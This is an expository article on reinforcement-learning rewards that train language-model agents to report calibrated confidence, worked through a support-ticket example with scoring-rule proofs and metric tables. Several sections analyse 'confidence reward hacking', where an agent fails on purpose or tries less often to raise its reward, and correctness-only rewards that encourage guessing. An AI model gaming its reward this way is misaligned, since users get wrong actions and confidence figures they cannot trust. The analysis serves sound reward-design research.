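# Training language-model agents to report calibrated confidence with their final actions

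## What does it mean for an agent's confidence to be calibrated?

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Statisticians developed this idea for human forecasters long before anyone applied it to large language models. A language model can also attach a number to its answer, and we can check that number in the same way.

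A language-model agent works through a task over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return, and then commits to a final action such as a diagnosis, a code fix, or a refund. Whoever relies on the agent has to decide whether to accept that action or look into it, and the agent's stated confidence helps only if it matches how often the agent is right. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a model that claims to be 95% sure and is right half the time is more dangerous than one that just gets the answer wrong, because its users get no cue to seek a second opinion.

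Developers can use reinforcement learning to train agents to report better confidence numbers. The agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of what follows is about which score to use.

### One agent, one ticket, one final action

Suppose a software company runs an agent that handles support tickets. A customer writes that the company charged her twice. The agent can search the billing records, read server logs and look up the refund policy. After some number of these steps, it closes the ticket by submitting a decision (refund the customer, refuse, or pass the case to engineers) and a confidence, for example "refund, 80%".

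*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) defines an agent as a policy, a rule that maps the history so far to the next action. In the example, the policy is the language model, and the history is the ticket plus all of the agent's actions and the tools' results so far. The policy is partly random, so two runs on the same ticket can differ. Everything outside the policy (the billing system, the logs, the program that connects them) is the environment, which executes each action and returns an observation.

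An episode is one run from opening a ticket to submitting a decision, and a rollout is an episode that the agent completes during training. The submission is the terminal action, which ends the episode. A grader then compares the decision with the correct resolution and records an outcome, Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure. The training algorithm receives a number for each rollout, called the reward, and adjusts the agent to raise the average reward. In practice the reward often equals the outcome, but it can differ.

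The stated confidence, c, is the probability of success that the agent reports with its final action. Ideally it equals P(Y = 1 | h), the probability that the episode succeeds given the history h. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that confidence should refer to the outcome of the whole episode rather than the correctness of each step, because long tasks allow many valid routes. For example, reading the logs before the billing records is neither right nor wrong, so only the final verdict on the episode gives an unambiguous label.

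When an agent submits "refund" with 80% confidence, the 80% describes how often decisions made on similar evidence turn out right. The submitted decision is already either right or wrong, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) grant in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the objective probability at that stage is 0 or 1. But they point out that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain.

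### Calibration and discrimination

Written out, an agent is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every confidence p that it uses.

If an agent is calibrated, its action succeeds on 80% of the tickets where it states 80% confidence. Calibration is a property of a collection of reports, so a single "refund, 80%" can't show whether the agent is calibrated, whether the refund turns out to be right or wrong. Calibration also depends on the stream of tickets. If the tickets get harder next month and the agent keeps stating the same numbers, it stops being calibrated even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

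Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its absolute level. An agent that states 99% on every ticket it gets right and 98% on every ticket it gets wrong discriminates perfectly, even though 98% is far too high for tickets it always gets wrong. Conversely, an agent that resolves half of its tickets correctly and states 50% on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which tickets to recheck. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction back to work on probability forecasting in the early 1980s.

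Calibration describes how well a model's stated confidence matches outcomes, regardless of how the model arrived at that confidence, so a calibrated model need not be sincere. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observe in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a model could achieve good calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

### Three metrics on ten tickets

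Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure of calibration. Sort the N reports into bins of similar confidence. For each bin m, which holds nₘ reports, take the success rate accₘ and the average stated confidence confₘ. Then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Lower is better. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

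Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Pick one success and one failure at random, and call their confidences c₊ and c₋. AUROC is the chance that the success carries the higher number, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ · P(c₊ = c₋)

A perfect ranking gives 1 and an uninformative one gives 0.5.

Suppose the agent states 0.9 confidence on five of ten tickets and gets three right, a success rate of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3. It states 0.5 on the other five and gets two right, a success rate of 0.4 and a gap of 0.1. Each bin holds half of the tickets, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20.

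For the Brier score, each success at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. Each ticket at 0.5 adds 0.25 whether it succeeds or fails. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.90, or 0.29 per ticket.

AUROC compares each of the five successes with each of the five failures, which makes 25 pairs. The success has the higher confidence (0.9 against 0.5) in nine pairs, the two are tied in twelve, and the failure has the higher confidence in four. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60, slightly better than chance.

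For comparison, another agent could make the same ten decisions but state 0.5 every time, and a third could keep the original split but state each group's actual success rate.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five tickets, 0.5 on five | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on the first five, 0.4 on the other five | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

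An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), but its reports are useless for telling which actions are likely to succeed. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) give the same example in a footnote to *Just Ask for Calibration* and write that ECE "completely fails to capture the confidences' discriminative power". Training or selecting agents on ECE alone could therefore produce such an agent.

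The constant report also has a better Brier score than the original one, even though the original contains some information. A decomposition published by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 explains why. The Brier score equals a reliability term (how far the numbers sit from the success rates), minus a resolution term (how far the success rates of the groups differ from the overall rate), plus a term that depends only on the overall rate. For the original agent this is 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29, so overconfidence adds more to the score than the information subtracts. Once the numbers are right, as in the last row, the reliability term is zero and the resolution term lowers the score to 0.24.

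AUROC has the opposite limitation because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the agent stated 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.98 instead of 0.5, AUROC would stay at 0.60 while ECE would rise to 0.485. Researchers therefore usually report several metrics together.

ECE also depends on how the stated confidences are binned. Suppose an agent states 0.7 on five tickets and gets two right, then states 0.3 on five others and gets three right. With a separate bin for each number, ECE is 0.30. With a single wide bin the errors cancel and ECE is 0, although the agent did better on the tickets where it was less confident. Real studies use more sensible bins, but Lin and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that the number and type of bins can change which method scores best. Figures from different papers aren't always comparable, because definitions of ECE also vary. Damani and colleagues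 average the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy over ten bins, whereas Tian and colleagues square the gaps.

Ten tickets are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few to judge an agent, because small samples add noise and push ECE upwards. No agent can get exactly half of five tickets right, so even a perfectly calibrated agent that states 0.5 on all five shows a gap of at least 0.1. An agent whose true accuracy is 90% when it states 0.9 would still get three or fewer out of five right about 8% of the time.

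### Why rewarding only correctness doesn't help

The standard reward for this kind of training is 1 if the grader accepts the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A decision with probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the agent states. If two rollouts on the double-charge ticket both end in a correct refund, one with 55% confidence and the other with 99%, both earn a reward of 1. This reward therefore gives the agent no reason to state its confidence honestly.

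The same reward encourages guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who wants the highest expected mark should never leave a blank. Suppose an agent handles a hundred tickets. It can work out sixty, and on each of the other forty a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. The agent scores 60 if it submits "cannot determine" on those forty and 70 on average if it guesses, so training on correctness favours guessing, even though the company then acts on an average of thirty wrong decisions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

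This shows that a correctness-only reward doesn't depend on the stated number and encourages guessing, but not that the number must drift upwards. The upward lean seems to have other sources. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes language models' tendency to produce high, round figures, which training on human preferences may reinforce. A correctness-only reward doesn't correct that tendency.

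Damani and colleagues used only the correctness reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then prompted the trained model for its confidence, ECE was 0.37, the Brier score was 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50. A model that claimed 100% confidence on every question would get the same figures at that accuracy. ECE can mean little by itself. It had improved from 0.53 before training as the model became more accurate, but the model's confidence still carried no information about which answers were correct.

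### Other places to look for a confidence

The stated confidence is text, and it competes with several estimates that don't rely on what the model writes about itself.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that it produces, and one can read a confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as substance. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer but split the probability between them. Token probabilities can also overstate confidence for agents and other models that reason at length before answering. Such a model has usually settled on a refund several sentences before it writes "refund" in its submission, so the word is nearly certain even when the conclusion is shaky. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared confidence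 estimators across three agent environments and found that one built on aggregate token probability was the weakest at telling successful episodes from failed ones.

A developer can also train a separate classifier, a second model that reads the task and the finished work and outputs a probability of success. A probe is a small classifier that needs less compute and takes the first model's internal activations as input. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, estimators built on internal representations had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and environment, so the activations evidently hold information about success that the output probabilities lack. But a probe requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model don't have, and a full-size classifier requires training and running two large models.

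How well these estimates perform depends on the metric. For the correctness-trained HotpotQA model, Damani and colleagues found that a linear probe had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55, while average token probability had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. The probe's estimates were fairly close to the model's actual accuracy but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Token probability ranked the answers fairly well, but its values should not be read as the chance that an answer is correct.

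Stated confidence takes almost no extra work to collect, works with any model that writes text, and is easy for readers to understand. The model can also reason about its evidence before giving a figure. But the figure is itself generated text, and Lin and colleagues note in their survey that a model's written explanations can misdescribe what produced an answer, and that stated confidence comes from a similar process.

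### From words to rewards

Lin, Hilton and Evans claimed in 2022 to be the first to show a language model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. If GPT-3 answered 61% of one type correctly, every question of that type got the label 61%.

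The training questions covered addition and subtraction, and the method generalised unevenly to other kinds of questions. On a test set of questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, the stated confidence had a mean squared error (the Brier score) of 0.220, against 0.374 when the probability of the answer's tokens was used as the confidence. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 0.155, slightly worse than the 0.153 from a constant confidence carried over from the training set. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule (a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability) would be more principled, but they used labelled examples because OpenAI's interface made that easier.

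A year later, Tian and colleagues prompted five chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, for an answer and a probability, without training them to give one. They found the stated probabilities typically better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling. The wording of the request mattered a good deal. On a set of science exam questions, ChatGPT's answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.256. Asking for one guess with a confidence lowered this only to 0.234, while asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065. Prompting mostly shifted the confidence numbers to a better level and barely changed how they ranked the answers. The area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered went from 0.752 to 0.763.

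Later work used reinforcement learning to train models' stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes training a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given, with a logarithmic score as the reward. Damani and colleagues combined the answer and the confidence in one reward. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that search the web and run code, and Hathidara has since applied it to confidence stated at every step of an episode.

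## How should a stated confidence be scored against the outcome?

A grader knows the stated confidence c and the outcome Y, but not the agent's true chance of success. Using only c and Y, the score has to ensure that honest reports earn the most on average. Statisticians solved this problem decades ago for forecasts of events the forecaster can't influence, such as rain. But an agent also chooses the action whose success it forecasts, so a score that works well for rain can reward the agent for failing on purpose.

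### Proper scoring rules

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, given what it has found out about the ticket. Let s(c, Y) be the score for stating c when the outcome is Y, with higher scores better. The agent doesn't know Y when it reports, so the best report is the one with the highest expected score:

p · s(c, 1) + (1 − p) · s(c, 0)

A scoring rule is proper if c = p maximises this expectation for every p, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

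Some natural scores, such as the absolute error penalty |c − Y|, fail this test. The expected penalty is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c, which is a straight line in c, so the best report is always 0 or 1, and an agent trained on this penalty would learn to round every confidence to one of those values. For example, an agent with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.42 on average if it states 70% but only 0.30 if it states 100%.

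Squaring the error fixes the problem. The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines:

E[(c − Y)²] = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. An honest report therefore has the lowest expected penalty, and a report that is off by d has an expected penalty d² higher.

Damani and colleagues list two other strictly proper rules next to the Brier score. Written so that higher is better, they are:

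- Logarithmic: ln c for a success and ln(1 − c) for a failure.
- Spherical: c / √(c² + (1 − c)²) for a success and (1 − c) / √(c² + (1 − c)²) for a failure.

For the logarithmic rule, the derivative of the expected score is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p. For the spherical rule, the expected score is the dot product of (p, 1 − p) with the unit vector in the direction of (c, 1 − c). This product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, which again means c = p.

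The three rules differ in how they treat mistakes. The table gives the score for a failed action at several levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence on a failure | Brier (negated) | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| 80% | −0.64 | −1.61 | 0.24 |
| 99% | −0.98 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 99.99% | −1.00 | −9.21 | 0.00 |

As the confidence stated for a failed action approaches 100%, the Brier and spherical scores level off, while the logarithmic score falls without limit. The logarithmic rule penalizes one failure at 99.99% about as much as thirteen failures at 50%. Some developers may want that severity, but the lack of a limit causes trouble once the agent can choose whether to succeed.

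### Why a confidence score alone isn't enough

If the agent reports honestly, c = p and the expected Brier-only reward is −p(1 − p). This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and lowest, at −0.25, when p = 0.5.

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of resolving the double-charge ticket. If it tries its best and states 70%, its expected score is −0.21. If it submits a decision it knows is wrong and states 0%, it scores 0, the highest possible score. Its calibration is also perfect, because none of the actions it gives 0% succeed. The logarithmic and spherical rules have the same flaw, since both give a failure stated at 0% the same score as a success stated at 100%.

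Damani and colleagues raise this concern about earlier methods that trained only for calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed the problem in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a small model on the Brier score alone or the logarithmic score alone, its accuracy ended near zero. They call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. The term covers wrong answers, and also abstentions if the grader counts them as failures.

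### Adding a reward for success

The obvious remedy is to pay for success as well. With weight k on the Brier term, the joint reward is

R = Y − k(c − Y)²

and its expected value follows from the two-line proof above:

E[R] = p − kp(1 − p) − k(c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, so honesty is still optimal for any positive k. At c = p the agent expects

W(p) = p − kp(1 − p)

The joint reward should also encourage the agent to make p as high as possible, so W must never fall as p rises. The slope of W is 1 − k + 2kp, which is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. The joint reward therefore meets this condition only if k is at most 1.

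With k = 2, W(p) = 2p² − p. This falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.125 at p = 0.25, then returns to 0 at p = 0.5. An agent with a 40% chance of success on a ticket expects −0.08 from an honest attempt and 0 from deliberate failure. The agent does better by failing deliberately on every ticket where its chance of success is below 50%.

A very small k is safe but gives the agent little reason to be accurate about its confidence. With k = 0.1, an agent that claims 100% when its real chance is 70% loses only 0.009 on average. The largest safe weight, k = 1, gives the strongest incentive for calibration, and it is the one that RLCR uses. The honest expected reward then simplifies to p². More generally, an agent that states c expects 2pc − c². With p = 0.7, it earns:

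- 0.49 if it states 70%
- 0.45 if it states 50%
- 0.40 if it states 100%

Damani and colleagues prove two results about this reward. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's probability of being correct. When confidence is stated this way, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose the evidence on the double-charge ticket gives "refund" a 55% chance of being the right decision, "refuse" 25% and "pass to engineers" 20%. If the agent states these probabilities as its confidence, the expected rewards are about 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by submitting the refund and stating 55%.

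These results describe the behaviour that maximises the reward. They don't guarantee that training will find it.

### Why the logarithmic rule can reward deliberate failure

Suppose a developer swaps the Brier term for the logarithmic score and keeps the reward of 1 for success. The agent now earns 1 + ln c for a success and ln(1 − c) for a failure. The rule is still proper, so honesty is still the best report for a given answer. The honest expected reward is

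W(p) = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At a success probability of p = 0.6, the expected reward for trying to succeed is −0.07. If the agent instead fails on purpose and states a confidence close to zero, it receives almost 0, so failing on purpose gives the higher expected reward even though the agent would probably have succeeded. Trying to succeed gives the higher expected reward only when p is above about 65%.

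A general formula explains the difference from RLCR. Write f(c) for the reward when the agent succeeds and g(c) for the reward when it fails. The honest expected reward is W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and its slope is

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)]

The bracket is the rate at which the expected reward changes as the agent moves its report away from p. Under a proper rule, p is the best report, so this rate is zero and the bracket vanishes. That leaves

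W′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

The agent's incentive to become slightly more likely to succeed equals the reward for success minus the reward for failure at the confidence it states. If this difference is negative over some range of confidence, a more capable agent gets a lower expected reward in that range.

At low stated confidence, an agent gets a higher confidence score for failing than for succeeding, because it predicted failure. The reward for success has to offset this difference. Under the Brier score, the difference is largest at a stated confidence of c = 0, where a failure scores 0 and a success scores −1, so a success reward of 1 is just enough. Under the logarithmic score, a success at a stated confidence of one in a million scores −13.8 while a failure scores almost 0. The difference grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no finite reward for success can offset it. Damani and colleagues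 prove that any bounded proper rule works if the reward for success is large enough, and the spherical rule, like the Brier score, needs a reward of 1.

Raising the reward for success shrinks the problem under the logarithmic rule. With a success reward of 5, W falls only while p is below about 0.7%. A developer can also bound the logarithmic score by forbidding extreme reports. Tan and colleagues did both in one of their reward schemes. They set the lowest possible confidence to 1/202 and multiplied the logarithmic term by 1/ln 202, about 0.19. With those numbers, success earns more than failure at every confidence the model can state.

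### A margin between success and failure

RLCR passes the test only just. At c = 0, a success earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a failure earns 0, so the gap is exactly zero. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan and colleagues argue that this overlap makes training sensitive to how hard the tasks are, and they saw accuracy fall in several search agents trained with RLCR's reward. They tried two alternatives. One is the joint reward above with k = 1/3. The other is the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR), which pays

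1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) for a success

−β₂c² for a failure

Here β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. Any success scores at least 1 and any failure scores at most 0, so a success always scores higher than a failure, whatever confidence the agent states.

Xuan and colleagues require only that the two weights are positive, but that isn't enough to make the reward proper. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives the best report:

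c* = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

The optimal stated confidence c* equals p for every p only if β₁ = β₂. In terms of odds, c*/(1 − c*) = (β₁/β₂) · p/(1 − p), so unequal weights multiply the agent's odds by a constant. If β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with a 70% chance of success should state 54%. If β₁ is twice β₂, it should state 82%. Such an agent would be miscalibrated even after perfect training. Its confidence would still rank tickets in the right order, and someone who knew the two weights could convert its reports back into probabilities.

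With equal weights β, MSCR equals (1 + β)Y − β(c − Y)², which is the joint Brier reward with more weight on success. Dividing by 1 + β gives the joint reward with k = β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. Setting β = 1/2 gives k = 1/3, so the two alternatives that Xuan and colleagues tried can be the same reward on a different scale. Any difference in their training results must come from the choice of weights, the scale or chance, because the kind of incentive is the same.

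The margin matters most on hard tasks. RLCR's honest expected reward is p², with slope 2p, so an agent that almost never succeeds at a task gains almost nothing from getting slightly better at it. MSCR with equal weights has W(p) = p + βp², with slope 1 + 2βp, so the slope is still 1 at p = 0. The table shows how much the honest expected reward increases when the agent's chance of success rises by five percentage points. The MSCR figures use β = 1 and are halved so that all three rewards run from 0 to 1.

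| Improvement in success rate | Correctness-only | RLCR | MSCR, β = 1, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.071 |

RLCR shifts the incentive to improve from hard tasks to easy ones. On a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, the reward for improving is less than a sixth of what the correctness-only reward offers. An agent that starts out overconfident on that task can raise its reward more quickly by lowering its stated confidence. Stating 50% earns −0.20 on average, while stating 5% earns 0.0025, even if the agent does the task no better. After that change, success earns hardly more reward than failure. RLCR never makes deliberate failure the better choice, but on hard tasks it does little to stop an agent from gradually learning to fail deliberately.

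### Which rewards are safe?

Tan and colleagues generalise these results to any pair of smooth functions f and g. They call a reward non-hackable if it has three properties:

- Interpretability: the reward for a success rises with stated confidence, and the reward for a failure falls.
- Proper scoring: the best report is the true probability of success.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest agent rises with its probability of success.

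Best effort matters because an agent can sometimes earn more by trying less often. Suppose the honest reward is higher at some lower success probability q than at p, the agent's probability of success when it tries properly. The agent can then try properly only a fraction q/p of the time, submit nonsense otherwise, and state q. It succeeds with probability q, so its report is honest and it collects the higher reward. For example, take the joint reward with k = 2 and a ticket that the agent could solve 20% of the time. If the agent always tries properly and states 20%, it earns −0.12 on average. If it tries properly only half the time and states 10%, it earns −0.08. A calibration plot would not reveal this, because the agent is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

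Tan and colleagues prove that a reward has the weak form of all three properties exactly when two conditions hold. (The weak form allows ties, so the reward never has to rise strictly.) There must be a function v(c), never negative, such that

f′(c) = (1 − c) · v(c) and g′(c) = −c · v(c)

and f must be at least as large as g as c approaches 0. If v is positive everywhere, the strict form holds as well. (Tan and colleagues state the theorem with h = −v.)

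The proof is short. Given the two equations, the expected reward changes with the report at the rate

p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c) = (p − c) · v(c)

This is positive or zero while c is below p and negative or zero once c is above it, so c = p is a best report. The gap between the rewards for success and failure, f − g, grows at the rate v(c), so it never shrinks as confidence rises. If the gap isn't negative at the lowest confidence, it isn't negative anywhere. The gap is also the slope of the honest reward, so an agent that reports honestly never loses expected reward by making success more likely. A developer can therefore test a proposed reward by taking the derivatives of f and g and checking the gap at the lowest confidence.

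| Reward | Success, f(c) | Failure, g(c) | v(c) | Gap as c → 0 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Weakly |
| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 2 | −1 | No |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Joint Brier, k = 2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 4 | −1 | No |
| Joint logarithmic | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 1/(c(1 − c)) | −∞ | No |
| MSCR, equal weights | 1 + β(1 − (1 − c)²) | −βc² | 2β | 1 | Yes |
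| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 1/(1 − c) | 0 | Yes |

The correctness-only reward gives no reward for failure, but its v is 0, so the reported confidence doesn't affect the reward. MSCR with unequal weights doesn't appear in the table because no single v satisfies both equations. The hybrid in the last row shows that a logarithm isn't a problem in itself. Its penalty for a confident failure is unlimited, but at low confidence failure never scores higher than success.

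Interpretability is redundant, since Tan and colleagues also prove that every proper reward has it in the weak form. They list it separately because it helps when the agent can state only certain confidence values.

### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

All strictly safe rewards have the same best report, but they penalize deviations from it differently. The expected loss in reward from stating c instead of p is the integral of (x − p) · v(x) from p to c, so v weights errors in each part of the confidence scale. Under RLCR, v is constant, and overstating by 20 points loses as much reward as understating by 20 points. Overstating loses more than understating by the same amount if v rises with confidence, and less if v falls.

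Tan and colleagues use this to arrange rewards along a spectrum. The correctness-only reward is at one end, followed by a family they call Overconfidence-k, with v proportional to 1/(1/k + c). (This k isn't the Brier weight. A larger k means a stronger lean.) RLCR is in the middle. A mirror-image family, Underconfidence-k, comes next, with v proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − c), and the Brier-log hybrid is at the far end. The table gives the average reward lost to each of two mistakes when the true chance of success is 70%.

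| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The correctness-only reward itself favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because it penalizes neither. Tan and colleagues place it at the overconfident end because Overconfidence-k approaches it as k grows.

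They explain the lean as an incentive for a model that is unsure of its own probability of success, but that uncertainty alone doesn't create one. Expected reward is linear in the probability of success, p, so an agent that thinks p is equally likely to be 50% or 90% does best to state 70% under every strictly proper rule. The lean matters when the agent can't control its stated number precisely. If its reports scatter around a target and overshooting loses more reward than undershooting, the best target is below p. Imperfect training could have a similar effect, and the models that Tan and colleagues trained did mostly lean in the predicted direction. A company that loses more from an overconfident refund than from an unnecessary check might therefore choose a reward that leans toward underconfidence.

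### The same rewards from risk thresholds

We can also derive this family of rewards from what the user will do with the confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose a marking scheme that discourages guessing. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold announced in advance. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average score is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

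In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first put a random confidence threshold t in each training prompt, but the model's refusals barely changed with t. They then had the model state a confidence c and applied the threshold afterwards, so that its answer counted if c was at least t and became an abstention otherwise. They didn't give the model t before it reported c, and they averaged its reward over all possible thresholds.

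If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the averaged rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

The integrals stop at c because the answer becomes an abstention, worth 0, at every higher threshold. At each threshold t, the agent's expected score is highest if its answer counts exactly when p is above t. Stating c = p achieves this at every threshold, so honest reporting maximizes the expected average score. Stating 90% when p is 70% leads to the wrong decision at every threshold between 70% and 90%, and each of these lowers the agent's expected score.

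The averaged reward satisfies the conditions of Tan and colleagues' theorem, with v(c) = w(c)/(1 − c) and a gap of zero at c = 0. They also prove the converse, that every weakly safe reward is an average of this kind plus one constant for success and another for failure, where the success constant is at least as large as the failure constant. MSCR with equal weights has a constant of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it rewards the agent for being right even when no user would have acted on the answer.

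The choice of w depends on how one measures the stakes. Weighting all thresholds equally, with w(t) = 1, gives f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which is the Brier-log hybrid. Wu and colleagues also weight all thresholds equally, but they arrive at RLCR's reward because they first rescale the marks so that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 2t − 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. This leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged but multiplies the stakes by 2(1 − t). With the original marks, setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) has the same effect and gives f(c) = 2c − c² and g(c) = −c². The hybrid is harsher on overconfidence because it keeps the original penalty for wrong answers, which grows without bound as t approaches 1.

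Wu and colleagues also try a weighting that concentrates on very low and very high thresholds, proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) between a small cutoff ε and 1 − ε. The result is a logarithmic reward:

ln(c/ε) / L for a success

ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) / L for a failure

where L = ln((1 − ε)/ε). Apart from a constant, this is a reward of 1 for success plus the logarithmic score multiplied by 1/L. With ε = 1/202, the multiplier is 0.19, almost exactly the one that Tan and colleagues chose to make the logarithmic rule safe. Deriving a reward from thresholds sets the balance between success and calibration automatically, so the developer no longer has to tune k. The developer does have to decide which thresholds matter, but that is a question about the users, and it is easier to discuss with them than a coefficient.

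Sometimes a developer would rather have the agent give up than guess, for instance when a wrong answer would spread a falsehood. Tan and colleagues suggest taking a safe reward and subtracting its values at a chosen confidence q, so that success earns f(c) − f(q) and failure earns g(c) − g(q). An honest agent's expected reward then rises with its chance of success p only when p is above q. But p must be higher still before trying beats giving up. If the starting reward is RLCR, an honest attempt has an expected reward of (p − q)², while giving up and stating a confidence of 0 earns q². With q = 30%, trying is therefore better only if p is above 60%. To make the agent give up below 30%, the developer would have to set q to 15%.

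### When only a few confidence levels are allowed

The proofs so far assume that the agent can state any number between 0 and 1. In practice it usually picks from a list, such as whole percentages from 0 to 100 or the words "low", "medium" and "high". Tan and colleagues prove that under a strictly safe reward, the best choice is either the nearest allowed value below p or the nearest one above it. If p lies beyond either end of the list, the best choice is the value at that end.

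If an agent can state only certain confidence levels, the reward determines whether it should round up or down. Suppose the levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, and the agent's probability of being correct is p. Under RLCR, stating c instead of p lowers the expected reward by (c − p)², so the agent should state the level nearest to p, switching from 50% to 90% when p passes 70%. Under the Brier-log hybrid, it should switch at about 75%, because that reward penalises overstatement more heavily.

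A short list also limits how well calibrated the agent can look. Under RLCR, this agent should say 90% for every ticket with a chance between 70% and 100%. If most of those tickets are near 75%, the agent will seem overconfident even though it is choosing the best value on the list. If it can report any whole percentage, rounding adds an error of at most half a percentage point.

Coarse lists create another difficulty for RLCR on hard tasks. If the agent must choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, its best report is 0% whenever its chance of success is below 5%. Success and failure both earn 0 at that report, so the agent has no incentive to raise its chance from 1% to 4%. MSCR avoids this because a success at 0% still earns 1. A finer scale that excludes zero also helps a little. Tan and colleagues let the model state whole numbers from 0 to 100 but score each number n as (n + 0.5)/101. The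 lowest confidence is then about 0.5%, which keeps the logarithms finite and makes success worth about 0.01 more than failure under RLCR.

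## How is the confidence report built into the environment and the training loop?

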